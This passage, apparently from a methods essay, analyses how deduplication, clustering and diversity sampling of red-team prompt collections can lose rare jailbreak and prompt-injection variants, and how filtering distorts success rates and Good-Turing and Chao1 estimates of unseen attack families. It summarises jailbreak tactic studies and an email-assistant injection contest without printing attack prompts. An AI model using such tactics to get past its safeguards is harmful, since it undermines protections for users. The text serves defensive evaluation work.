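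If k-means makes the same division, the rare prompts contribute no error because they are all located exactly at their centroid. The common prompts have a variance of 1/12, so their error is 990/12, or 82.5.

The alternative is to cut the common prompts at 0.5 and put the rare ones with the upper half. Each half then has 495 common prompts and a quarter of the original variance, for an error of about 10.3. Adding the 10 rare prompts to the upper half, which is centred on 0.75, adds:

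(495 × 10 / 505) × (2.5 − 0.75)² ≈ 30.0

The total is about 51, below 82.5, so k-means gets a lower error by splitting the common group and absorbing the rare one. For isolating the rare family to give the lower error, the family would need 22 prompts instead of 10, or a position of about 3.3 instead of 2.5.

The upper cluster's centroid is now at about 0.78. A filter that keeps the prompt nearest to each centroid will keep two common prompts and lose the rare family. A filter that keeps the farthest prompt will keep a rare one from the upper cluster, because the rare prompts are 1.7 from that centroid and the cluster's common prompts are at most 0.3 from it. SemDeDup would also keep the family, because it uses the clusters only to limit which prompts it compares, and the rare prompts match only one another.

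More clusters can solve the problem. With three clusters, giving the rare prompts their own cluster and splitting the common ones in half gives an error of about 21, while splitting the common prompts in three and grouping the rare ones with them gives about 36. But a real collection may have many rare families, and its maker does not know in advance how many clusters those families need. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted their contest prompts into 500 clusters, the average cluster held about 416 prompts, so a family of 10 could easily have shared a cluster with a much larger one.

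### Prompts outside every cluster

A filter that deletes only matching prompts always keeps a rare variant that matches no other prompt. But HDBSCAN can leave such a variant unassigned to any cluster, and it is lost if the collection's maker discards unassigned prompts as noise.

HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size sets the smallest group that can count as a cluster. If the minimum is 15, a family of 14 prompts cannot form its own cluster, even if the prompts are nearly identical and nothing like the rest of the collection. The program will either label them as noise or include them in a larger cluster. Discarding noise can therefore delete a whole family, while any threshold filter would have kept at least one of its prompts.

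The loss can be large, since HDBSCAN left 92,615 of Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest prompts unassigned. People who build prompt collections could instead follow GPTrace, which allows clusters of two and keeps each unassigned crash as its own group. They would then have many more groups to review.

Clustering can also hide rare attacks from people who read only a summary. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns which combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics work against a model. In one run against Llama-3-70B, the version designed to explore widely made 1,552 successful attacks, using 1,321 different requests and 1,414 tactics. HDBSCAN sorted the successful requests into 14 topics and the tactics into nine families, such as role-playing and obfuscation. The researchers used these groups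 to describe their results and did not delete anything. However, a developer who read only the list of nine families could not tell whether one of the 1,414 tactics was unlike all the others.

### The long tail of jailbreak tactics

The tactics in that experiment came from a much larger project, which gives a rough idea of how many rare methods a collection might contain. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) extracted jailbreak tactics from two public records of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It selected 16,854 prompts and used GPT-4 to list and define the tactics in each, which produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt. It then embedded each definition and clustered the embeddings at a threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters.

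Comparing definitions gets closer to comparing methods than the usual approach of comparing whole prompts. Two attacks with completely different wording can fall in the same cluster, and a single prompt can contribute tactics to several clusters. A rare variant that closely resembles other attacks might also get its own definition if GPT-4 detects the difference.

The 5,688 clusters contain an average of 18.5 tactics each, but we can infer little about rare tactics from that average. The clusters could all be similar in size, or a few could be very large while thousands contain only one tactic each.

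Separately, the LMSYS tactics formed 2,526 clusters and the WildChat tactics formed 3,903, for a total of 6,429. Combined, they formed 5,688, or 741 fewer. If combining the sources merged only clusters that appeared in both, 741 clusters were shared and the other 4,947, or 87 percent, came from a single source. Each source supplied more than 43,000 tactics, so a common method should appear in both. Most single-source clusters are therefore probably small, which suggests a long tail of infrequent tactics.

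Part of that tail may be an artefact, because GPT-4 could define the same tactic in two ways whose similarity falls below the threshold, and each definition would then start its own cluster. The contrast between nine families and 5,688 clusters suggests that the number of methods also depends heavily on how finely a program divides them, although Zymet and colleagues also clustered far fewer tactics.

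If most of the clusters are small, the choice of representative matters less for them than whether small clusters are kept at all. A cluster with one member has only one possible representative. But a minimum cluster size of 15 would remove every cluster with fewer than 15 tactics. That could be most of the clusters if a few very large ones pull up the average of 18.5.

The researchers do not seem to have reduced each cluster to a single tactic, since Zymet and colleagues drew on a pool of 13,311 tactics from the project, more than twice the number of clusters. Some rare attacks were probably lost earlier, when the researchers selected the prompts. They kept a conversation only if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the response, and only if the prompt also drew a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B, a small model. These filters removed attacks disguised well enough to escape the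 moderation tool, and attacks that worked only on other models, before the clustering step.

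## How diversity sampling treats unusual prompts

A duplicate filter's threshold determines how many prompts remain. In diversity sampling, the user sets that number, perhaps because people will read every prompt or because each one costs money to run. A program then selects that many prompts that differ from one another. This discards most of the pool, including many prompts without duplicates, so an isolated rare variant that a duplicate filter would keep may be lost. Whether it is kept depends on how the program measures diversity.

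### Spread, coverage and balance

A set of selected prompts has good spread if its members are far apart, and good coverage if every prompt in the pool is close to a selected one. It has good balance if each labelled category gets a suitable share of the selected prompts.

Suppose the library's pool contains 1,000 pleas, one crossword and 60 accidental messages from readers who leaned on the keyboard. A selection of ten prompts could do well on spread, coverage or balance without including the crossword. Ten accidental messages could have excellent spread, though none would be near a plea. Ten pleas would have little spread but would cover almost the whole pool. If the maker had labelled each prompt by the novel it concerns, ten pleas about ten different novels would also be balanced.

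### Greedy k-centre

The k-centre method judges coverage by the worst case. It looks for a set *C* of *k* prompts that makes the largest distance from any prompt in the pool *X* to its nearest chosen prompt as small as possible:

min over *C* of maxₓ∈*X* min_*c*∈*C* |*z*ₓ − *z*_*c*|

Here *z* is a prompt's embedding. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for a large pool, so programs use a greedy shortcut. They start with one prompt, then repeatedly add the one farthest from the nearest prompt already chosen. *DynaSchedBench* (2026) uses this rule to choose scheduling problems for testing AI agents. It starts with the hardest problem and notes that the rule covers the boundaries of the space.

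Diversity sampling that always picks the prompt farthest from those already chosen will pick isolated prompts early. If every embedding has a length of 1, two prompts with a cosine similarity of *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart. Pleas with a similarity of 0.95 to one another are 0.32 apart, and a crossword with a similarity of 0.2 to each plea is 1.26 from all of them. If the pool contains only pleas and the crossword, a program that starts with any plea will choose the crossword next. It would do the same with a million pleas, because the method ignores how many prompts are in each region.

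Diversity sampling helps much less with a rare variant that closely resembles other prompts. If the question about living characters has a similarity of 0.9 to the nearest chosen plea, it is only 0.45 away, and the program won't choose it while any other prompt is farther from those already chosen. In a varied pool, the sample may be full before then.

### Facility location

Facility location judges coverage by the total over the whole pool. Its name comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. For a pool *V* and a chosen set *A*, it maximises:

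*f*(*A*) = Σᵢ∈*V* max_*j*∈*A* *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompts *i* and *j*, so the total is the sum of each pool prompt's similarity to the nearest chosen prompt. The usual algorithm repeatedly adds the prompt that raises this total most. This greedy method always reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible total.

Every prompt in the pool counts equally, so a family with 1 percent of the prompts has about 1 percent of the weight. Suppose 990 readers send pleas and ten send crosswords, and the program has already chosen one plea. Adding a crossword would raise the ten crosswords' similarity to their nearest chosen prompt from 0.2 to about 0.95, for a total gain of about 7.5. Adding a second plea would gain 9.9 even if it raised the 990 pleas' similarity by an average of only 0.01, so the program would choose the plea. It would choose a crossword once another plea would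 add less than 7.5. If the pool had only one crossword, adding it would gain only 0.8, and the program might choose it much later.

*Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) treats k-centre's tendency to pick outliers as a problem when choosing training examples, which facility location addresses by using average distance instead of the worst case. But in a red-team collection, the outlier may be the prompt that the maker most wants to keep.

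The method also has a practical difficulty, which Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Coresets Before Score Sets* while choosing small subsets of ordinary AI benchmarks. Almost any prompt is somewhat similar to most of the pool, so the first few choices captured nearly all of the attainable total, and later gains were too small to guide the selection. They therefore kept only the *t* highest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero, with *t* = α*n*/*k* for a pool of *n* prompts and a budget of *k*. They tuned the constant α. If it is too large, the original problem returns, and if it is too small, all candidates have nearly the same gain and the order becomes largely arbitrary.

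This change also affects how large a family must be for one of its prompts to be chosen. With 1,000 prompts, a budget of 50 and α at 1, each prompt keeps 20 similarities. A plea that serves 20 others adds about 19 to the total, a crossword that serves a family of ten adds about 9.5, and a lone crossword adds 1. Once the chosen pleas begin to overlap, the crossword from the family of ten has a good chance of being chosen, but the lone crossword still has very little.

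Yao and colleagues tested their method on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, using responses from 18 models. For budgets of 70 to 200 prompts, facility location reproduced the models' full scores better than 12 other methods. That is good evidence that it can estimate scores from a small subset, but a subset can reproduce a score without keeping rare prompts. When a subset contains no prompts from a benchmark, the researchers leave that benchmark out of the average, so losing it has little effect on this measure if the models' scores on it were close to their average. They similarly warn that errors for different abilities can cancel out in an overall score, making a distorted subset look accurate.

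### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, gives each possible subset a probability that rises with its variety. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) uses one to select examples for detecting harmful content, with this formula:

P(*Y*) = det(*K*_*Y*) / det(*K* + *I*)

*K* is a table of the similarities between all the prompts, *K*_*Y* is the part of the table that covers the subset *Y*, and *I* is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The denominator is the same for every subset, so only the numerator matters when comparing them. For two prompts with similarity *s*, the numerator is 1 − *s*², which is about 0.10 for two pleas with a similarity of 0.95, and 0.96 for a plea and a crossword with a similarity of 0.2. For larger sets, the determinant in the numerator is the square of the volume that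 the embeddings span, and it is zero if any two prompts are identical.

A program can use these numbers in two ways. It can look for the subset with the largest determinant, which in a pool of 1,000 pleas and one crossword always includes the crossword. Or it can draw a subset at random according to the DPP's probabilities, which will usually miss the crossword. Each pair that includes the crossword is almost ten times as likely as a pair of pleas, but there are 499,500 pairs of pleas and only 1,000 pairs with the crossword. A random draw of two prompts therefore includes the crossword about 2 percent of the time, and a draw of ten about 15 percent, compared with 0.2 and 1 percent under uniform random selection.

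The choice of sampling method may matter little for other purposes. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing reference examples by an approximate search for the largest determinant worked only slightly better than choosing them uniformly at random.

### Quotas

The most direct way to balance a sample is to reserve places in it for each category. A quota can protect an attack that sampling by any distance measure would miss, because the number of places doesn't depend on how many prompts the category contains or where their embeddings lie. For example, a dataset maker who has labelled questions about living characters as a separate category can reserve a place for them, even though they closely resemble pleas.

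Reserving places in proportion to a category's size gives much weaker protection. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) tested an attack method on 50 HarmBench requests chosen to represent several risk categories. In a set of 50, a category with 1 percent of the pool would get half a place, so the maker has to round it up to one or down to none. A minimum of one place per category solves this, but uses up the places quickly if there are many categories.

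Quotas, like FairDeDup's list of groups, can protect only the categories that someone has named. If the library's staff don't know that a crossword can contain an attack, they will probably file the prompt under "puzzles" or "other", where it competes with harmless prompts for selection. The maker also needs a rule for choosing prompts within each category, and a random choice is still likely to miss a few unlabelled variants. Clustering can suggest categories that nobody has named, although k-means may merge small families into larger ones.

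The labels must also describe the property that the maker wants to vary. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to write attacks with many different goals. The attacks did well on traditional measures of diversity, but the researchers noticed that the model often relied on a small set of tactics, so they introduced a measure that compares attacks by style or tactics. A sampler that uses ordinary embeddings, or quotas by type of harm, could likewise choose prompts that have varied goals but use few tactics.

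### When the unusual prompts are noise

The main objection to seeking spread is that gibberish, failed attempts and misfiled prompts, like rare attacks, may be unlike everything else. If the library's 60 accidental messages each have a similarity of about 0.15 to every other prompt, they are 1.30 from their nearest neighbours, slightly farther than the crossword is from its own. A k-centre program that selects 50 prompts, starting with a plea, will then choose 49 accidental messages and never select the crossword.

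Choosing the set with the largest determinant also tends to select random strings, because they are far from every other prompt. Facility location mostly avoids them because they represent no other prompts, but it neglects the lone crossword prompt for the same reason. A rule that uses only distance cannot distinguish a new attack from a random string when both are equally far from everything else.

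Research on programs that write attacks gives some evidence that rewarding diversity can encourage gibberish. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model with rewards for prompts that differed from its earlier ones. An earlier method of this kind, Curiosity Red Teaming, needed a penalty for gibberish to keep the prompts comprehensible. *DiveR-CT* replaced that penalty with a limit on gibberish. A program that selects from a finished pool can't invent gibberish to earn a reward, but it will favour any that the pool already contains.

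Zhao and colleagues also found that a poor measure of novelty can reward repetition. Curiosity Red Teaming compared each new prompt with the average of all earlier ones, which let the attacker keep repeating an outlier. Suppose the history contains 1,000 pleas and one crossword. A copy of the crossword has a similarity of 0.2 to each plea and 1 to the original, so its average similarity is 0.2008 and it still looks almost completely new. They instead compared each prompt with only its nearest neighbours. The k-centre rule already does this, but a sampler that maximises the average distance between chosen prompts could keep several copies of one strange message.

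The obvious reply to the noise objection is to remove invalid or unsuccessful prompts first, then select a diverse set from the rest. This would work well for the accidental messages, because a reader can see that they ask for nothing. A sensible filter could follow Zhao and colleagues, who set a threshold for how unsafe a response must be and treated attacks above it equally, since a classifier score of 0.96 rather than 0.83 is little evidence of which attack is worse. Ranking prompts by score instead may produce many versions of the most reliable attack.

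However, filtering can discard real attacks, and many of those may be rare ones. A test for gibberish can reject an encoded attack because it looks meaningless. A test for success can reject an attack that seldom works, or one that works only on a model the collection's maker did not try. The maker can reduce these losses by decoding suspicious strings, trying each prompt several times and keeping the rejects in a separate file.

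Another option is to combine distance with a score instead of filtering first. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a version of k-centre that gives more weight to queries on which models disagreed. Among similar queries, it favours the one with the most disagreement. A red-team version could weight prompts by severity, so that a dangerous attack could be selected even if it was fairly similar to prompts already chosen. This would help keep rare variants of common attacks, but someone would first have to recognise that they are dangerous.

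### Selecting attacks that have already worked

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, give the most direct evidence on choosing red-team prompts by success. They ran existing attack programs on four small open models, called development models, to create a large pool of prompts for 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. They then chose 500 prompts as a benchmark and tested it on ten other models. They compared four selection rules:

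- RandomSelection chooses prompts at random.
- RankBySuccess counts how many development models each prompt broke and takes the prompts with the highest counts.
- BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn, choosing one prompt for each until the benchmark is full.
- CombinedSelection chooses the most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining 300 places by RankBySuccess.

BestPerGoal is a quota with an extra rule. In the published pseudocode, a prompt gets credit only for breaking models that no prompt already chosen for the same goal has broken. Suppose that, for one goal, the first prompt breaks models A, B and C, the second breaks A and B, and the third breaks only D. RankBySuccess ranks the second above the third. BestPerGoal selects the first and then the third, because the second breaks no additional model. It can therefore keep an attack that works on only one development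 model.

The table gives results for single-message attacks. A goal counts as included if the benchmark has at least one prompt for it, and as reached if at least one of those prompts breaks the model under test. The table averages goals reached over the ten models. Two models count as separated if the 95 percent intervals for their attack success rates do not overlap.

| Rule | Attack success rate | Goals included | Goals reached | Model pairs separated |
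|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomSelection | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% | 75.6% |

Ranking by success raised the attack success rate by almost 29 points, but it dropped 45 of the 200 goals, while random selection dropped ten. It also reached hardly any more goals than random selection did, and the extra successes were mostly on goals that some prompt could already reach. CombinedSelection kept every goal and lost only 1.5 points of the success rate.

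Checking only broad categories would not have revealed this loss. The benchmark that RankBySuccess produced still had prompts from all seven of HarmBench's harm categories, and its prompts came fairly evenly from the four attack programs. Ranking by success therefore didn't eliminate any of the broad methods. The experiment can't show whether the ranking eliminated rare methods within them, because it measures diversity by goal.

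The effect on comparisons between models is less clear. RankBySuccess separated 32 of the 45 pairs of models, and random selection separated 39. Zhang and colleagues explain that models look alike when most prompts break most of them. They chose BestPerGoal partly to separate models better, and it separated 38 pairs. But with attacks that take several messages, it separated only 28, fewer than any other rule.

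The order of the models was fairly stable. When the researchers built a new RankBySuccess benchmark without any of the original 500 prompts, its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the first, with four of the 45 pairs changing order. Removing one family of development models changed the order of two or three pairs. This stability is reassuring for a benchmark, but two sets of prompts can produce the same safety ranking even if both omit the same rare attack.

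### Attacks that work only on other models

RankBySuccess gives a score of zero to an attack that fails on all four development models. Such an attack can enter the benchmark only if fewer than 500 prompts in the pool score higher, which is unlikely in a large pool. BestPerGoal gives it a slightly better chance. Once the prompts chosen for a goal have broken every development model, the remaining prompts all score zero, even those that often work. An attack that has never worked may then be selected, but only if the program's tie-breaking favors it.

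Zhang and colleagues tested whether the chosen prompts depended too much on particular development models. Removing both Llama models from the development set lowered the attack success rate on a larger Llama model from 93.8 to 93.6 percent. Removing the Gemma model lowered the rates on two other Gemma models by 1.6 and 0.6 points. The chosen attacks carry over to other models, but these experiments did not include the rejected attacks. Finding out whether those would have worked elsewhere would require running them on the ten test models.

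One test model, a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, shows why the rejected prompts could matter. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. The RankBySuccess benchmark broke this model only 7 percent of the time. The defence may be that strong, or the rate may be low because the benchmark contains attacks that work on ordinary models, and different attacks defeat circuit breakers. A developer could investigate by reserving some places in the benchmark for prompts that failed on every development model, or by adding a model with an unusual defence to the development set.

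### Removing prompts that are easy to classify

A filter can also remove prompts because their labels are easy to predict, without comparing prompts with each other. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used this approach on training data for a safety classifier that covers eight languages spoken in Southeast Asia. Language models wrote the data, which consisted of safe, sensitive and harmful prompts about local culture, with responses. Such synthetic data often repeats the same structures. For example, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands, so a classifier may learn to recognise commands instead of harm.

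The filter uses a bag-of-words classifier, which looks at which words a prompt contains and ignores their order. Each word *v* gets a weight for its association with a label *y*:

*w* = *p*(*v*, *y*) log[*p*(*v*, *y*) / (*p*(*v*) *p*(*y*))]

Here *p*(*v*, *y*) is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label. The classifier adds up the weights of a prompt's words to predict its label. The filter then removes the 0.2 percent of examples whose correct labels the classifier predicts most confidently. It recalculates the weights and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, a reduction that would take about 70 rounds.

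This filter should keep most isolated rare variants. Suppose a dataset has a million examples, half of them harmful. A word that appears in 10,000 examples, 9,000 of them harmful, has a weight more than 7,000 times that of a word that appears in a single harmful example. An attack in unusual words therefore gives the classifier little evidence of harm, and the filter keeps it. The filter also keeps harmful prompts whose words normally appear in safe ones, which are useful for training.

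A rare attack that closely resembles a common one is more likely to be removed. The classifier ignores word order, so two attacks with the same words get the same score even if they work differently. The filter also doesn't keep an example of each pattern, so it can remove every prompt that follows an obvious one. Recalculating the weights makes this less likely, because a pattern becomes less predictive as the filter removes its examples.

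The noise objection applies here too. If someone has labelled a harmful prompt as safe, the classifier will probably predict "harmful" and give the recorded label little confidence, so the filter will keep the example. The effect was probably small. Native speakers checked 3,200 examples and rated 8.24 percent as low quality in both writing and labelling. If those examples came from the filtered data, and the filter had kept every low-quality example, filtering would have raised the low-quality share from about 7.2 percent to 8.24 percent.

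## What removal does to counts, success rates and estimates of unseen attacks

How much it matters that a filter distorts the frequencies of attacks depends on what those frequencies measured in the first place.

### What a count measures

Suppose the library's collection contains 300 pleas and one crossword. The pleas might come from many readers, from one reader who pleaded with the chatbot 300 times, or from a language model that tends to write pleas when told to write attacks. A developer can use the count to predict what readers will do after release only if the pleas came from many readers.

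Records of real conversations come closest to measuring how often people use an attack. Counts of machine-written prompts measure how easily a generator produces each kind of attack. For example, the mix of queries that Jones and colleagues sampled depended on their attacker model and on the wording of the instruction they gave it. In a contest, counts mostly measure how much effort participants put into each kind of attack, which the rules influence.

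In the email-assistant contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the first phase drew 370,724 submissions containing 169,598 distinct prompts, and the second drew 90,916 containing 38,497, so each distinct prompt appeared a little more than twice on average. This was partly because participants tried the same prompt on several of the contest's 64 sub-levels, each with its own combination of model, defence and way of retrieving emails. Some submissions were not attacks, because participants also sent messages just to see how the defences reacted. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the prizes favoured hard sub-levels and early solutions.

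In the second phase, the organisers altered the frequencies more directly by adding a blocklist that rejected first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. An attack family could therefore be common in one phase and rare in the next, even if people were just as inclined to use it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a sub-level's attack success rate reflects both its difficulty and how much effort teams spent on it. Suppose a team fails 99 times against one chatbot, finds a working prompt on the hundredth try, and then sends that prompt once to a second chatbot, where it also works. The success rates are 1 percent and 100 percent, although the same prompt beat both. To reduce this problem, the researchers also report a team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a sub-level that solved it. In this example, it is 100 percent for both chatbots.

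The team success rate does not measure effort, so the researchers also counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model told to flag attacks. The standard deviation for the classifier was 426, almost five times the average, so a few very long runs must account for much of the total. A collection maker who kept only the distinct prompts could not calculate either average. Abdelnabi and colleagues prevented this problem by publishing every raw submission with a time and a team identifier.

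### Repeats by one author and repeats by many

Author identifiers also let analysts separate one person's repeats from repeats across many people. Afsar (2026) does this for descriptions of software tools rather than attacks in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets language models call outside tools provided by programs called servers. Afsar compared the tools on 195 servers with those in two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and UltraTool.

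After removing exact repeats, Afsar counted a tool as a near-duplicate if its weighted word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to those of any other tool. A second count excluded pairs from the same server or, for the benchmarks, the same task.

| Collection | All pairs | Pairs from different servers or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on real servers | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL | 16.7% | 16.4% |
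| UltraTool | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Every near-duplicate among the real tools came from descriptions repeated within a single server, whereas almost all of BFCL's came from different tasks. Afsar points out that the comparison is uneven, because a server has 14.2 tools on average and a BFCL task has 1.8. Ignoring pairs within a BFCL task therefore removes far fewer pairs than ignoring pairs within a server.

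The same calculation would work for a red-team contest, with teams in place of servers. If all 300 pleas came from one team, the count would measure that team's persistence, whereas pleas from 300 teams would mean that many people use this attack, even if they learned it from one another.

Afsar also tried limiting each server to 10 tools, which cut the share of near-duplicates from 2.8 to 0.9 percent. Limiting the number of prompts from each contestant would reduce the influence of prolific contestants without any measure of similarity, but it could also discard a rare attack that one of them found.

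### Pooled and family-average success rates

Suppose the library's collection holds 1,000 attempts from three families:

| Family | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleas | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Role-plays | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Crosswords | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The pooled rate is 26 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 2.6 percent, which is the chance that an attempt drawn at random from this mix succeeds. The family average is the mean of the three families' success rates, 30.3 percent. That is the chance of success for someone who picks a family at random and then picks a random attempt from it. An attacker who knows which family works best would succeed 80 percent of the time.

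The pooled rate predicts the success rate of future attempts only if the mix of attacks stays the same. If someone publishes the crossword attack and it grows to half of all attempts, the pooled rate will rise to about 41 percent, even though the chatbot has not changed.

The family average depends on where the maker draws the boundaries between families, but not on how many attempts each family has. If the maker splits the pleas into sick relatives and lost books, each with a success rate of 1 percent, the average falls from 30.3 to 23 percent. Two careful teams could easily draw the boundaries differently and report different family averages for the same attempts, although their pooled rates would be the same.

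Removing only some of the repeats gives a rate between the two. If a filter keeps 100 of the pleas at random, the collection has 200 attempts and an expected 18 successes, or 9 percent. That is neither the success rate of the attempts people made nor the rate when every family counts equally.

The email contest shows a similar shift. In the first phase, the assistant called its sending tool in about 41,000 of 371,000 submissions, or 11 percent. Among distinct prompts, the figure was 25,323 of 169,598, or 15 percent. The rate rose partly because Abdelnabi and colleagues counted a distinct prompt as successful if it had triggered the tool at least once, so a prompt tried on ten sub-levels had ten chances to qualify. Anyone who merges repeated attempts has to choose such a rule, and this one always gives a rate at least as high as the prompts' average success rate.

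### Recovering the original rate from group sizes

A maker who keeps one prompt from each family can still estimate the pooled rate by recording how many prompts each one represents. The method is inverse-probability weighting. A prompt that a filter picked at random from a group of 900 had a 1 in 900 chance of being kept, so it gets a weight of 900. The estimated rate is:

*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ *y*ᵢ

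Here *N* is the original number of attempts, *n*ᵢ is the size of group *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the kept prompt succeeded and 0 if it failed. In the example, the expected value is (900 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.80) / 1,000, or 2.6 percent.

The estimate is right only on average over many random selections, and no single selection gives a figure close to 2.6 percent. There is a 71 percent chance that the crossword is the only kept prompt that succeeded, which gives an estimate of 1 percent, and an 18 percent chance that none succeeded, which gives zero. If the kept plea is one of the nine that worked, the estimate is at least 90 percent.

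Keeping ten prompts from each family reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 9.4 to 2.9 percentage points, which is still larger than the rate itself. It is better to store each group's size and number of successes. The maker can then calculate the pooled rate exactly and work out what it would be for a different mix of attacks.

Weighting also fails if some prompts had no chance of being kept, as when a filter always keeps the most typical prompt in each group. Suppose the most typical plea and role-play fail and the most typical crossword works. The weighted estimate is then 1 percent, however many times the maker reruns the filter. If the filter instead keeps the most successful prompt from each group, all three succeed and the estimate is 100 percent. The group sizes show how many prompts each representative replaced, but not whether those prompts would have had the same result.

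### Estimating the share of attacks not yet seen

Frequencies can also help a developer judge how much a collection has missed. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, describes a method for animals and gives Alan Turing much of the credit for it. A naturalist catches *N* animals at random and writes *n*ᵣ for the number of species that appear exactly *r* times. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately:

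*n*₁ / *N*

The reason is that each of the *N* animals is equally likely to have been caught last. The last animal belonged to a new species only if no other animal in the sample shares its species. This is true of *n*₁ animals, so the chance is *n*₁ out of *N*.

Suppose readers make 200 attempts to get the library's chatbot to reveal an ending. The attempts fall into 12 attack families, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The estimated chance that the next attempt belongs to a new family is 4/200, or 2 percent. This is a share of attempts and doesn't measure severity. It could include one unseen family or hundreds, and any of them could be more harmful than the 12 already found.

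Good also shows how to estimate the frequency of a family that the collection does contain. Instead of using *r*/*N* for a family seen *r* times, the method replaces *r* with:

*r*\* = (*r* + 1) *n*ᵣ₊₁ / *n*ᵣ

For the four families seen once, *r*\* is 2 × 2/4, or 1, so each has an estimated frequency of 0.5 percent, the same as its share of the sample. If only one family had appeared twice, the estimate would be 0.25 percent. Good advises smoothing the values of *n*ᵣ first and notes that the results are more reliable when *n*₁ is large. With only four families seen once, the 2 percent estimate is rough.

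A second method estimates the number of families that exist. It comes from the statistician Anne Chao, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review its development. The version for individual observations, known as Chao1, adds an estimate of the unseen families to the *S* families already seen:

Total = *S* + [(*N* − 1)/*N*] × *n*₁² / (2*n*₂)

For the library's 200 attempts, this gives 12 + (199/200) × 16/4, or about 16 families.

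The formula gives a lower bound. If family *i* has probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the expected number of unseen families is Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ. The expected numbers seen once and twice are similar sums. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected number unseen is at least the last term of the formula, with expected values in place of *n*₁ and *n*₂. The two are equal if every family is equally common. When some families are much rarer than others, the formula underestimates how many remain unseen.

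No similar formula gives an upper limit without further assumptions. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* explains that there may be many classes too improbable to appear in any finite sample. The estimate of 16 is therefore a reason for a developer who has found 12 families to keep looking, but more may remain even after 16 are found.

### How filtering breaks these estimates

If a filter keeps one prompt from each of the 12 families, *N* and *n*₁ are both 12, so Good's method estimates the chance of a new family as 12/12, or 100 percent. Because *n*₂ is zero, Chao's method needs a separate version of its formula, which replaces *n*₁²/(2*n*₂) with *n*₁(*n*₁ − 1)/2. The estimated total is then 12 + (11/12) × 66, or about 73 families. Any collection with one prompt from each of 12 families would give the same two figures, however thoroughly people had searched.

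Removing only exact copies can also distort the estimates. Suppose a filter deletes 100 copies, including one prompt from each of the two families that appeared twice. Six families now appear only once among the remaining 100 prompts, so the estimated share of unseen attacks triples to 6 percent, and the estimated total number of families rises from 16 to 27.

Wrongly merging attacks has the opposite effect. If the filter groups two of the families seen once with the pleas, and the maker counts each group as a family, the collection appears to contain only ten families, two of them seen once. The estimated unseen share falls to 1 percent and the estimated total to 11 families. The collection looks more complete because the filter does not distinguish some attacks from others. Stored group sizes can correct the errors caused by deleting repeats, but not this one.

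For the email contest, the estimates depend on how one defines a family. Abdelnabi and colleagues derived their 12 families from successful second-phase attacks with a language model, but they did not label all 208,095 distinct prompts by family, so *n*₁ and *n*₂ are unknown. The HDBSCAN clusters are a poor substitute. If that run covered every distinct prompt, counting each of the 92,615 unassigned prompts as its own family would put the unseen share at about 45 percent. Discarding them as noise would leave no family with only one member, so the estimate would be zero.

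### When attackers copy one another

These methods assume random sampling even when every repeat is kept. Good assumes a random sample from a very large population, and Chao and Colwell assume that survey units are random and independent of one another. Attack attempts usually aren't random and independent, because people repeat attacks that work.

Suppose each person who found one of the four rare families sends the attack twice more. No family now appears only once, so the estimated unseen share falls from 2 percent to zero and the estimated total falls from 16 to 12, even though nobody has searched any further. Copying by attackers therefore makes a collection look more complete than it is, and deleting repeats usually makes it look less complete.

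Ecologists have a similar problem with animals that live in herds or flocks. Chao and Colwell describe one remedy, which is to record only whether each species appeared in a given sample (a trap, plot or timed survey) instead of counting individuals. Their formula then uses the number of samples in place of *N*, and the numbers of species found in exactly one and exactly two samples in place of *n*₁ and *n*₂.

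In a red-team contest, each contestant or team could count as one survey. Suppose 40 readers made the library's 200 attempts, five families came from one reader each, and two came from exactly two readers each. The estimated total is 12 + (39/40) × 25/4, or about 18 families. If one reader sends the same attack 50 times, the repeats no longer affect the estimate.

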